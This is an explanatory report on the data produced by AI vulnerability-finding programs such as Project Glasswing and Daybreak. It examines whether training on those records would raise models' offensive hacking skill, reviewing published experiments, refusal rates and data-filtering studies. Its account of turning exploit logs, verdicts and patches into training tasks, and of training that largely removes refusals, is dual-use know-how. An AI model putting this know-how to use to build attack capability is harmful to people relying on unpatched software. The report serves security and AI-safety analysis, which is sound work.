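# Who controls the data from AI vulnerability-finding programs, and can it be kept out of training?

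## What data does a defensive vulnerability program produce?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids, such as reveal another person's data or run a stranger's commands. Finding a serious one used to take rare expertise and a lot of time. In 2026 AI companies began giving the people who build and maintain software access to their strongest models, so that these defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers used them. This work produces records, including logs of what the models tried, demonstrations that a flaw is real, reviewers' judgements, and repairs. An AI developer could train a new model on those records, which might make it better at both attacking and defending software. Who controls the records, and whether anyone can keep them out of training, depends first on what they contain and who makes them.

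The best documented program is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it held back from general release. According to its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company then had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such a model. The programmer Simon Willison reported at the launch that the partners included Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and that Anthropic put up $100 million in usage credits. In June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organizations from over 15 countries, some of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and had scanned more than 1,000 such projects by May.

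OpenAI's counterpart, Daybreak, began on 11 May 2026 (eWeek, *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*). It includes Codex Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes repairs. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported in June that the tool had covered more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and an automatic check counted more than 500,000 as fixed. Daybreak also includes Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with the security firm Trail of Bits and which pays researchers to work with open-source maintainers. Since August, approved users have had two levels of access: Daybreak Blue, with general-purpose models and safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, with models that OpenAI trained specifically for security research.

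An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that the vulnerability is real, often well short of a full exploit. Triage means checking whether a reported flaw is real, how severe it is and who must fix it. A patch is the change to the code that removes the flaw, and until a patch exists, the flaw is a zero-day. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maintainer first and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. The period of secrecy before publication is the embargo. Once the flaw is public, it usually has a CVE record, a uniquely numbered entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue.

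### One flaw, from suspicion to fix

The flaw CVE-2026-5194 shows what data each stage produces. It affected how wolfSSL, an open-source library that secures internet connections on billions of devices, checks whether a website's certificate is genuine.

The search produces the first data. Mythos Preview works as an agent, a model connected to tools so that it can open files, run programs and act on the results. A log called the trajectory records each step, including wrong guesses and dead ends. During the search, a suspicion develops into a candidate vulnerability. In this case the model also built an exploit. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could have used it to host a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate to the visitor.

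Triage came next. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the public card for the finding, credits Anthropic's own security team with this step and leaves the space for an outside firm's rating blank. Claude had rated the flaw critical, and wolfSSL's maintainers later agreed. But the ratings for CVE-2026-5447, a different wolfSSL flaw, differed. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VV0PRKKV · wolfssl/wolfssl* lists high from Claude and medium from both the outside firm and the maintainer. Triage can therefore produce a reviewer's verdict, up to three severity ratings, and a record of any differences between them.

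Anthropic logged the flaw and reported it to wolfSSL on 26 March 2026, and wolfSSL acknowledged the report that day. The report describes the cause and how to reproduce the problem. Anthropic did not attach a working reproducer but invited wolfSSL to ask for one if needed. It attached a suggested patch and a change to one of the library's automated tests, which are small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should. A good test fails on the flawed version and passes on the repaired one. wolfSSL released its fix on 8 April, 13 days after the report, close to the two-week average that Anthropic gives for serious flaws.

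Publication happened in two steps, and they differ a great deal in what they gave away. The CVE record appeared on 9 April. The copy in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) consists of a short paragraph on the flaw, the affected versions and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Anthropic's much fuller card followed, with 2 June as its recorded date. (The public may have had to wait longer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic had updated its public list only twice by September, in bulk, so that recorded dates do not match the day an entry really appeared.)

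Each card has a more detailed document behind it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the document's fields: the project, the exact version of the code, the location of the flaw, a technical description, steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings, and a fingerprint of the proof of concept. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file that lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered the file, without revealing its contents. The fields do not include the trajectory or the proof of concept itself. The public eventually gets a description of the result, while whoever ran the model keeps the log of how the model got there.

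The program produces no record of whether people install a released patch. A patch protects only those who install it, and for a library inside billions of devices, many manufacturers and users must do so. Anthropic counts releases and warns that they do not guarantee wide installation.

### How such records can train a model

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its behavior. Program data can feed that process in several ways.

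The simplest way to train on this data is imitation. A developer collects the trajectories that ended in success and trains a model to predict each action from everything that came before it. The new model then becomes more likely to take similar actions in similar situations. The trajectory is far more useful for this than the finished report because it records the steps that led to the finding.

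Reinforcement learning can train a model without example solutions. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check decides which attempts succeeded, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. The hard part is usually getting enough realistic tasks with a reliable check. A confirmed vulnerability is already close to being such a task, because it includes real software with a known flaw, along with a proof of concept, a patch and a test that help a computer tell success from failure. Public benchmarks have a similar structure. As OpenAI describes them, CyberGym measures whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, and ExploitGym measures whether it can turn them into working exploits. A vulnerability record can therefore be useful for training models to attack software even if it contains no attack, since a patch and a test written purely for defense may be enough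 to define the task.

Verdicts can serve as labels, meaning answers attached to examples. A model trained on thousands of candidate flaws, each marked real or not real, gets better at telling the two apart. That skill helps defenders filter out false alarms, and it equally helps attackers decide which suspected flaws are worth pursuing. A model can also learn from severity ratings which real flaws matter.

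Developers train models for this kind of work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to get better at tasks such as finding zero-days and developing exploit chains. The announcement shows that a laboratory with a defensive program also has a use for this type of data. It is not evidence that records from Daybreak went into the model, because OpenAI did not say there which data it used.

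Training on this data differs from giving a model a document to read while it works. Codex Security can take in existing findings from scanners, public advisories or a company's ticketing system and write patches for them. Anthropic gives approved security teams "skills", which are written instructions for recurring jobs that it and its partners have developed, along with software that organizes the model's search. In these cases the text stays in the model's context for the length of a session and doesn't change the weights. If the owner withdraws the document, the next session starts without it, whereas withdrawing it after training doesn't remove its influence, which is by then spread through the weights.

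The boundary is slightly blurred in practice. When a model reads an old vulnerability report, the session produces a new trajectory that somebody could train on. And anyone who obtains a well-written skill file gets some of what a program has taught its participants, without training a model.

### How many records there are

Only Anthropic's open-source scans come with detailed public counts. As of May 2026, they had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which Mythos Preview itself rated as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those and found 1,587 valid.

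The remaining 165 findings, the false alarms, are also useful as training labels. They are scarce, and a model cannot learn to tell a real flaw from a convincing false alarm by seeing only real flaws. Reviewers confirmed 1,094 of the valid findings as high or critical, and the other 493 were less serious than the model had estimated. Each of the 1,752 findings therefore comes with an expert's confirmation or correction of the model's judgement.

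The later figures come from Anthropic's dashboard and from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Its researcher Patrick Garrity has followed Glasswing critically since its launch. The September figures are in Garrity's analysis, and the November figures are in Anthropic (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Anthropic's open-source scans | 22 May 2026 | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
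|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Assessed by reviewers | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | – | 6,376 |
| Found valid | 1,587 | – | 6,009 |
| Entries in the public ledger | – | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Ledger entries marked "fixed" | – | 202 | 217 |
| "Patched upstream" on the dashboard | – | 421 | 629 |

Several of these category names can mislead. A candidate is any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it, so 37,966 is not a count of vulnerabilities. Multiplying it by 94.2%, the share of reviewed findings that proved valid, would not give a reliable count either, because the firms have looked at only about 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic sends them the ones that look most serious first (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

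"Valid" is also a broad category, which includes real bugs that someone else had already reported or that the maintainer will probably never fix. Because Anthropic counts a duplicate of a real bug as valid, the rate of valid findings could rise while duplicates piled up in the ledger, a combination VulnCheck finds odd. The duplicates do affect the number of distinct flaws. By November Anthropic had marked 1,654 ledger entries as repeats of its other findings, up from 2 in September.

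The ledger lists the findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. An entry contains only a fingerprint and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainer. Anthropic then adds the status and severity, and it reveals the project and the kind of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. VulnCheck therefore overstates how much has been disclosed when it describes the 7,349 entries as "made public". Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, 3,225 were sent directly to maintainers, without a check by an outside firm, so the news report *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) is wrong to treat all 5,276 entries that are neither duplicate nor withdrawn as validated vulnerabilities.

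Cornelißen reconciles the two counts of fixes by explaining that the 217 are the part of the 629 that the ledger marks "fixed". Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" as a patch that landed after the report was sent, but has no entry for "fixed". The 629 is therefore the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have repaired. The smaller number grew by only 15 in two months, which probably reflects bookkeeping more than repairs. Even so, 629 patches is a small share of 5,087 reports. Anthropic attributes this to overworked maintainers and the time patches take.

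As potential training data, the collection is very uneven. It has tens of thousands of candidates, each with a trajectory, but only about 6,400 verdicts from the firms (367 of them rejections) and a few hundred patches. Runs in which the model found nothing also leave trajectories, but no count includes them. Some of the records describe flaws that are still open. In May Anthropic had 827 confirmed, serious vulnerabilities that it had not yet reported, and in November it wrote that many confirmed bugs were still waiting because of a lack of capacity. Until these flaws are patched, the records are dangerous to anyone who relies on the software, whether or not a model ever trains on them.

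Maintainers are becoming a larger source of verdicts. Through Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), a service that opened in October, projects can sign up to get reports from the model that no human has reviewed. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have judged 25 of 34 such reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were of low severity. VulnCheck takes this as a reason to doubt the 94.2% rate, but the comparison is weak because security firms reviewed the findings behind that rate and did not review these reports. Each of the 25 verdicts is still a label, and unpaid maintainers did much of the work of producing such labels.

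### Who makes the records

Three kinds of work produce program data, and they put it in different hands.

When a Glasswing partner scans its own code, the records concern software that the partner owns. These scans may well produce the largest body of serious findings. In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. None of these findings enter the ledger, and Cornelißen notes that outsiders cannot see what Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch. Many partners also have the model write the patches, so the whole process from suspicion to repair can take place within one company's use of the model.

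How much of that sequence the company can see depends on the product. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, receive each finding with a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. SecurityWeek reported in August that they do not get the model's raw outputs. A customer may therefore own the code and the finding without ever receiving the trajectory. The contract determines what the laboratory may do with the data it holds.

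When a laboratory scans open-source code, it runs the agent itself and initially holds all the data, including the trajectories, the proofs of concept and the candidate vulnerabilities that nobody has reviewed. The maintainers receive a report. OpenAI's researchers, for example, used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and reported them to Google. The company also says the model found over 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system. The patches and tests that maintainers write in response are normally public, like the rest of their code.

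Outside firms also hold some of the data. The six that work for Anthropic reproduce each issue, judge it, rate it and write the report, so the expert verdicts originate with them. Some firms work for more than one laboratory. Calif, for example, reported the second wolfSSL flaw on Anthropic's behalf and is a partner in OpenAI's Patch the Planet, where researchers check findings and patches before maintainers see them.

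A single flaw can involve all of these parties. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, from October, describes how Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. PHP's maintainers led the repair, and Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the flaw was made public. The security company Wiz had found the flaw independently, so there is a separate set of records that neither OpenAI nor Calif produced.

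## How much does such data improve a model's ability to attack?

The value of these records to an attacker depends on what a model can already do without them. Any model worth training further has read a vast amount of public code, along with CVE records and published exploits, and it can reason about programs it has never seen. What matters is how much program data adds to that. Write B for everything in a developer's ordinary training mix, P for the program data, and S for the finished model's score on a test of offensive skill. The gain is then

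S(B + P) − S(B).

This number is easy to misread. It shrinks as B gets stronger, because a model that already solves nearly every task in a test has little room to improve. It comes out too large if the same flaws appear in both the test and the training data, since the model may then repeat memorized answers instead of working them out. Any extra training may also make an agent better at using its tools, so a fair comparison needs a copy of the model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary programming. The score can also rise because the model refuses less often, even if it is no better at attacking. Many models refuse security requests, and tests usually count a refusal as a failure.

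### Training on public substitutes

Published experiments use public material, such as hacking exercises, in place of data from vulnerability-finding programs. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, the organizers hide a short string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program, and a player solves the task by extracting it. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, had two open models attempt 658 such exercises and kept 486 logs of successful attempts. They then trained smaller models from the Qwen3 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to imitate the logs.

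*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), by Chen, Li and colleagues at Cisco and Michigan State University, used finished exploits instead of logs. The researchers paired more than 4,500 CVE records with code from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits. To test the model, they had it draft a proof of concept from public information about a flaw, and GPT-5.2 graded the draft from 0 to 26.

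In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the largest model in these experiments on logs of an agent working on publicly known vulnerabilities, and released the result as OpenAegis. They tested it on CyberGym, in which the agent reads a description of a known flaw and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the software but not the repaired one.

| Study | Base model | Added data | Test | Before | After |
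|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 486 successful trajectories | 323 CTF exercises | 20.3% | 31.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion weights | Over 4,500 CVE records with exploits | 46 remote code execution flaws | 6.58 of 26 | 9.38 of 26 |
| Chen and colleagues | Same model | Same data | 22 path traversal flaws | 13.53 of 26 | 10.18 of 26 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen 3.5, 397 billion weights | Successful trajectories (number not given in the main text) | CyberGym | 29.6% | 58.1% |

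More than half of the overall gain in the CTF result came from easy exercises for high-school students, where the success rate rose from 60.0% to 83.5%. On exercises from professional competitions, it rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, or from about two tasks out of 40 to seven.

Zhuo and colleagues found that the gain grew almost in proportion to the number of trajectories, up to the 486 they had. That pattern may not continue with more data. An earlier model with the same base reached only 33.4% after training on 9,464 simulated trajectories, 19 times as many. Either the gains from adding trajectories shrink quickly, or logs of real runs are much more useful than simulated ones. The comparison doesn't show which is true, but the second explanation would make program data more valuable, because its trajectories come from real software and experts have checked many of the results.

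Written explanations were also useful. When the models that generated the trajectories could consult a player's published account of an exercise, the average number of exercises they solved rose from 168 to 217. A detailed vulnerability report resembles such an account, so withholding the original log may achieve less if someone with the report can have another model produce a similar log.

The Cisco study gives much weaker evidence. Training improved the drafts for remote code execution (running one's own commands on somebody else's machine) but made them worse for path traversal (reading files outside the folder a program is supposed to serve). Chen and colleagues suspect that path traversal mostly depends on remembering simple patterns, while remote code execution requires longer reasoning, which their examples included.

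Only part of the improvement was in attacking ability. The largest share, 0.87 of the 2.80 points, came from drafts that avoided destructive side effects. The score for hitting the right flaw in the right way rose from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5. The grading model compared the exploits with reference versions, and nobody ran them. The Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights scored 10.44 on remote code execution without being trained on the exploits, so choosing a larger general model helped more than training the small one on thousands of them.

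OpenAegis shows by far the largest gain, 28.5 percentage points, but that gain is also the hardest to interpret. Yang and colleagues took many of their training tasks from ARVO and OSS-Fuzz, two public collections of software flaws that CyberGym also draws on. Their main text mentions no step that removed CyberGym's tasks from the training data, and if the two sets overlap, some of the gain comes from memorization. Zhuo and colleagues removed three overlapping exercises, and Chen and colleagues kept their test flaws separate.

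That probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though, because the model's working habits also changed. In the runs the researchers analyzed, the number of times it compiled programs with a tool that exposes memory errors rose from 155 before training to 1,795 after. The share of runs in which it submitted five or more guesses fell from 10.4% to 2.0%. Such habits should carry over to unfamiliar software. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the overall score which part of their method produced the gain.

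CyberGym also covers only one part of an attack, which is a different task from finding an unknown flaw or turning a crash into control of a machine.

In both trajectory studies, a weaker model learned from a stronger one's successes and then outperformed it. The better of the two models that produced the CTF logs scored 30.3% on the tests, slightly below the 31.9% of the model trained on them. GLM 5.2, which produced the logs for OpenAegis, solved 43.3% of CyberGym by itself and 46.5% with a written procedure. Program data is therefore likely to be most useful to a developer whose model is weaker than the one that generated it. For a laboratory training the successor to its own best model, the trajectories mostly record what that model could already do, and the new information is in the reviewers' verdicts and the maintainers' repairs.

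The written procedure also shows how much a document can help a model without any training. GLM 5.2 got its slightly higher score with 15 minutes per attempt instead of an hour. Similarly, the models Chen and colleagues tested wrote better drafts when the prompt contained more public information about the flaw, although the benefit leveled off.

### Are failed attempts the scarce ingredient?

Both trajectory studies discarded the runs that failed. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues think this is a mistake. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), they say the internet is full of write-ups of how an attack finally worked but has almost no records of the failed attempts that came before. They consider the lack of these records, and of records of long multi-step attacks, the main bottleneck in training security models. In an appendix, they give a ratio of 49 failures for every success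 and call it the critical training signal for precision.

Dahiya and colleagues give no source for the number and report no experiment comparing a model trained with failures to one trained without them. The claim is also about precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, rather than the ability to break into more systems. All five authors work for SuperIntel. They test its models against those of the large laboratories and conclude that security needs specialized models of the kind SuperIntel has built.

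Their results give the idea limited support. SuperIntel's defensive model wrongly flagged 9.7% of harmless functions as vulnerable, while the general models flagged between 15% and 46%. But its developers made it answer "harmless" when in doubt, which lowers false alarms regardless of the training data, and it missed more real flaws than several competitors. The comparison also leaves out the 80-billion-parameter open model that SuperIntel started from, so it does not show what the added data contributed.

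The company's attack model found about as many vulnerabilities as general models did when the researchers placed each of them in the same framework. Its main advantage was that it did not refuse. The largest improvement in the study came without any training. On five test applications with 118 known vulnerabilities, an agent running on Claude found 17 when it received only a simple instruction, 36 when it also had professional tools, and 83 when it had written testing procedures as well. (These totals come from adding up the paper's results for each application. They do not match its summary, which puts the coverage of the first two setups at 4–8% and 10–19%.)

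Failures may still have some value. Successful trajectories usually contain wrong turns, so training data made up only of successes still includes mistakes, but only ones that the agent recovered from. It includes no searches that should have been abandoned. Reinforcement learning does use complete failures, since it compares good and bad attempts at the same task, but the model in training normally generates those attempts afresh, which reduces the need for old logs.

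Defensive programs produce many failed runs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD, which cost less than $20,000 in total and yielded one serious flaw and several dozen other findings. Most logs from such a search record no finding. If those logs turn out to be valuable for training, the benefit goes to whoever ran the model.

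Reviewers' verdicts may contain a clearer training signal. In April, experts checked 198 reports for Carlini and colleagues and agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of them. The much larger set of verdicts from May includes 493 lowered ratings, which give a later model more corrections to learn from.

Researchers could test the value of failed attacks as training data without using data from the vulnerability-finding programs. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes 5,541 logs of attacks on simulated company networks, each marked with its outcome. Its developers release the logs under a research-only policy. Training one copy of a model on only the successful attacks and another on all the logs would directly test SuperIntel's claim.

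### What specialized training did for GPT-5.6-Cyber

The experiments so far started from models well below the best available. GPT-5.6-Cyber comes closer to a test on one of the best models, because it is OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6 Sol with additional security training.

The most striking figure in OpenAI's announcement comes from an evaluation designed to measure how often a model responds instead of refusing. On a set of requests involving tasks such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with the relaxed safeguards of Daybreak Blue. An earlier specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%. The increase from 2.0% to 95.0% therefore means that the model has largely stopped refusing such requests, not that its ability has increased fiftyfold.

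Tests of skill gave mixed results:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6-Cyber compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit | Better |
| Internal zero-day test | Find new flaws in current open-source code, demonstrate them and judge their severity | Better |
| Internal discovery and reporting test | Find serious flaws, demonstrate them and write a good report | Worse |
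| ExploitBench | Build a full exploit for the V8 engine, with more protections switched on | Worse within 300 turns; the gap narrows at 600 |

OpenAI credits the specialized training for the lead on the zero-day test and attributes the lower reporting score to shorter, less detailed reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber also tends to reason at greater length than GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of its advantage may come from using more computation on each task. Refusals could also have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the tests it lost, but they cannot have been a general obstacle, since it did best on ExploitBench, which is entirely about writing exploits.

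These results suggest that specialized training brings real but narrow gains when the base model is already strong. OpenAI's risk assessment is consistent with this. The company rates both models "High" for cyber capability. It saw improvement on some of the tasks it had trained for directly, but judged that this was not enough to reach its "Critical" level. It is unknown how much of the gain came from data like Daybreak's.

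Training on enough program data could make a model more useful to attackers by weakening its refusals, even if it added no skill. Every trajectory in the data shows a model doing security work without refusing, and a skilled model is no use to an attacker if it refuses. None of the experiments with public substitutes measured this effect separately from gains in skill.

### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

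Mythos Preview is the best evidence that a model can become a strong attacker without program data. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic compared it with the company's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 when the researchers repeated the experiment. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6's best result was a single crash of middling severity.

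Anthropic's explanation is that it "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities, which instead followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. News coverage made the statement broader. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the dangers emerged "not from any specialized cyber training". (The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

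Anthropic denied only that it had trained for the capabilities it was describing. The training data may still have contained exploits, CVE records or hacking exercises, and some of the programming tasks used in training may have involved finding or fixing a vulnerability. A model trained on large amounts of public code will also have read many security patches. B, the ordinary training mix, could therefore include a fair amount of security material. The denial also comes from the company itself, and outsiders cannot inspect the data to check it.

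Glasswing's own records, at least, cannot have caused the jump. The program began with this model, so its trajectories and verdicts did not exist when Anthropic trained the model.

Outside evidence confirms part of the leap. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write exploits, into one index. It puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 2 to 3 months ahead. Some of the figures came from the laboratories, but others came from the British government's AI Security Institute.

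The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In April, 21 notable organizations published 142% more high and critical vulnerabilities than their 2025 level, and in May they published 262% more. But spending on the search also rose, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Its analysts see clearer improvements in Mythos Preview's lower rate of false alarms and better judgement of severity.

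In June, two months after Glasswing began, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which Epoch AI considers modestly better at cyber tasks than its predecessor. The benchmark scores don't show whether data from the program caused the improvement, because the two models may differ in many ways.

General progress can thus make a model much better at attacking, even if its developer keeps every trajectory from defensive programs out of training. Those trajectories could still improve the model further, but they are less of a bottleneck.

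### Experiments that remove data

Researchers have also tested the reverse, leaving a subject out of training and measuring what the model then lacks. Most of this work concerns biology and medicine. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But the models could still use the information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

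Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing individual tokens from the training data reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less harm to other abilities. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and the largest needed 7,000 times as much computation to make the same progress on medical text.

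Some developers already filter the training data for specialized biology models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. It also cites findings that undoing filtering through later training takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing other safeguards.

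No comparable experiment on cyber data appears to be public, and there are good reasons not to assume the result would be the same. A model that has never read a virus's genome can hardly deduce it from chemistry textbooks, whereas a software vulnerability is in the code the model is examining. The most serious flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years, so there was no text about it for a filter to remove. The model found it by understanding how the program worked.

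That understanding comes from the same material that makes a model useful to programmers. Someone who learns to debug a program learns how it can fail, and an attack often consists of making it fail on purpose. *DETER* (2026) describes the general difficulty with filtering, which is that the remaining data can still teach the unwanted subject along with the wanted ones, and filtering more heavily removes more of both. Filtering enough data to meaningfully reduce a model's cyber skills might also make it worse at ordinary programming.

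An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, cites emerging evidence that filtering may work better against complex harmful behavior, such as help with weapons, than against simple behavior, such as offensive text. It gives strong coding ability as an example of a capability that is valuable for legitimate work but can also be misused in cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead distinguishes between broad domains of knowledge, where filtering seems more effective, and narrower behaviors. Cyberattack is hard to classify this way. Its complexity would favor filtering under the 2025 update's distinction, but much of it consists of using knowledge that the model needs anyway.

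Withholding program data would also be a much smaller change than any of these. The biology and medicine experiments removed a subject from the start of training. A developer that excludes its program data still trains on public code, public CVE records and the exploits in public archives. Even if an experiment showed that filtering out all cyber material worked very well, that would be little evidence about the effect of excluding only the data that defensive programs produce.

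### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a model on records from Glasswing, Daybreak or a similar program, and no laboratory appears to have published a controlled test that did. A simple test would give copies of one model the same amount of further training on different data: one on program trajectories, one on trajectories from old public flaws, and one on ordinary programming. The laboratory would then test every copy on vulnerabilities discovered only after training, count refusals separately from failures, and measure how well each copy repairs software as well as attacks it. Further copies could show what the verdicts and the failed runs contribute.

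Anthropic and OpenAI have the models and records for such a test. The comparison with old public flaws would be the most informative part. If program trajectories gave no larger gain than those from old public flaws, keeping the program trajectories out of training would do little to limit offensive skill, and the stronger reason to guard them would be the unpatched flaws they describe.

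## How was control over vulnerability records and exploit code settled before AI?

Security researchers have argued since at least the 1990s about how much to publish about flaws that attackers could use. Their compromise combines a public catalogue of known flaws, open archives of exploit code, and periods of secrecy that end on a deadline. It developed piecemeal, often under pressure from people who suspected software companies of hiding flaws instead of fixing them.

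### A shared list of flaws

In the late 1990s each security tool came with its own database of flaws and its own names for them. MITRE, a nonprofit company that runs research centers for the US government, ran into this problem when it tried to combine several tools to protect its own network. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) compared how different sources covered one file-sharing system. One database had 4 entries for the system's flaws and another had 20, a scanner made 13 checks, and an emergency response center had issued 6 advisories. One flaw went by three names. Matching 20 databases directly to one another takes 190 translation tables (N(N − 1)/2 for N databases), but matching each of them to one common list takes only 20.

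David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE proposed a shared list of software vulnerabilities at a workshop in January 1999. By the end of April, a draft listed 663 flaws from public sources, including the exploit database of "a well-known hacker site". The list opened to the public that September with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*.

Baker and colleagues accepted that any public discussion of flaws might help an attacker, but their list covered only flaws that were already public, which limited the risk. They wanted no restrictions on its distribution, because a restricted list could not serve as a common reference. Large commercial databases already existed, but copyright kept most of them from open use.

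MITRE later let other organizations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, assign CVE numbers themselves. They include software companies, open-source projects and national response teams. An authority can reserve a number while a flaw is under embargo, so that everyone working on the fix can refer to the flaw without telling the CVE team what it is. SecurityWeek, in *CISA*, put the number of authorities at more than 400 in 2024 and over 460 in 2025.

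The original CVE format allowed only 9,999 numbers a year, and the program had to extend it in 2014. By October 2026, the catalogue held over 300,000 records (Rijo, 2026, *CVE*). O'Flaherty (2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*) reports a forecast of 96,000 new records for 2026 and attributes the growth to AI-assisted research.

### What a record leaves out, and who may reuse it

The CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a CVE record as a number, a status, a brief description and a set of references, without information on risk, fixes or technical details. The stated reason for leaving these out is that other databases already have them and the catalogue exists to link those databases, rather than any need for secrecy.

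Current records often contain more than that description suggests. Numbering authorities can add a severity score. The program also asks them to mention, where possible, the type of flaw, the access an attacker needs, and the code or inputs involved. Each record must also cite a public source, which may be a full analysis or an exploit.

The numbering system was built to help defenders' tools exchange data, but it also made training data easier to assemble. A developer can use a vulnerability's number to gather its description, patch and exploit from different websites and join them into one example, as in Chen and colleagues' training set. For training, the number may therefore be more useful than the text beside it.

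MITRE holds the copyright in the CVE list, and the CVE Program's *Terms of Use* give everyone a perpetual, irrevocable and free license to copy it, distribute it and prepare derivative works. The only condition is that copies include MITRE's copyright notice and the license. The program's FAQ allows reuse only if people do not modify the list, but the license has no such limit. The license does not restrict the purpose of use, so a company training an attack model has the same rights as a hospital checking its servers. People who submit material also grant an irrevocable license. The license does not cover pages that a record links to, which have their own terms.

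The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides much of the analysis that CVE records lack. It copies every CVE record and adds data such as a severity score and the affected products, a process called enrichment. These additions are public labels, similar to some of the verdicts reviewers produce for Glasswing.

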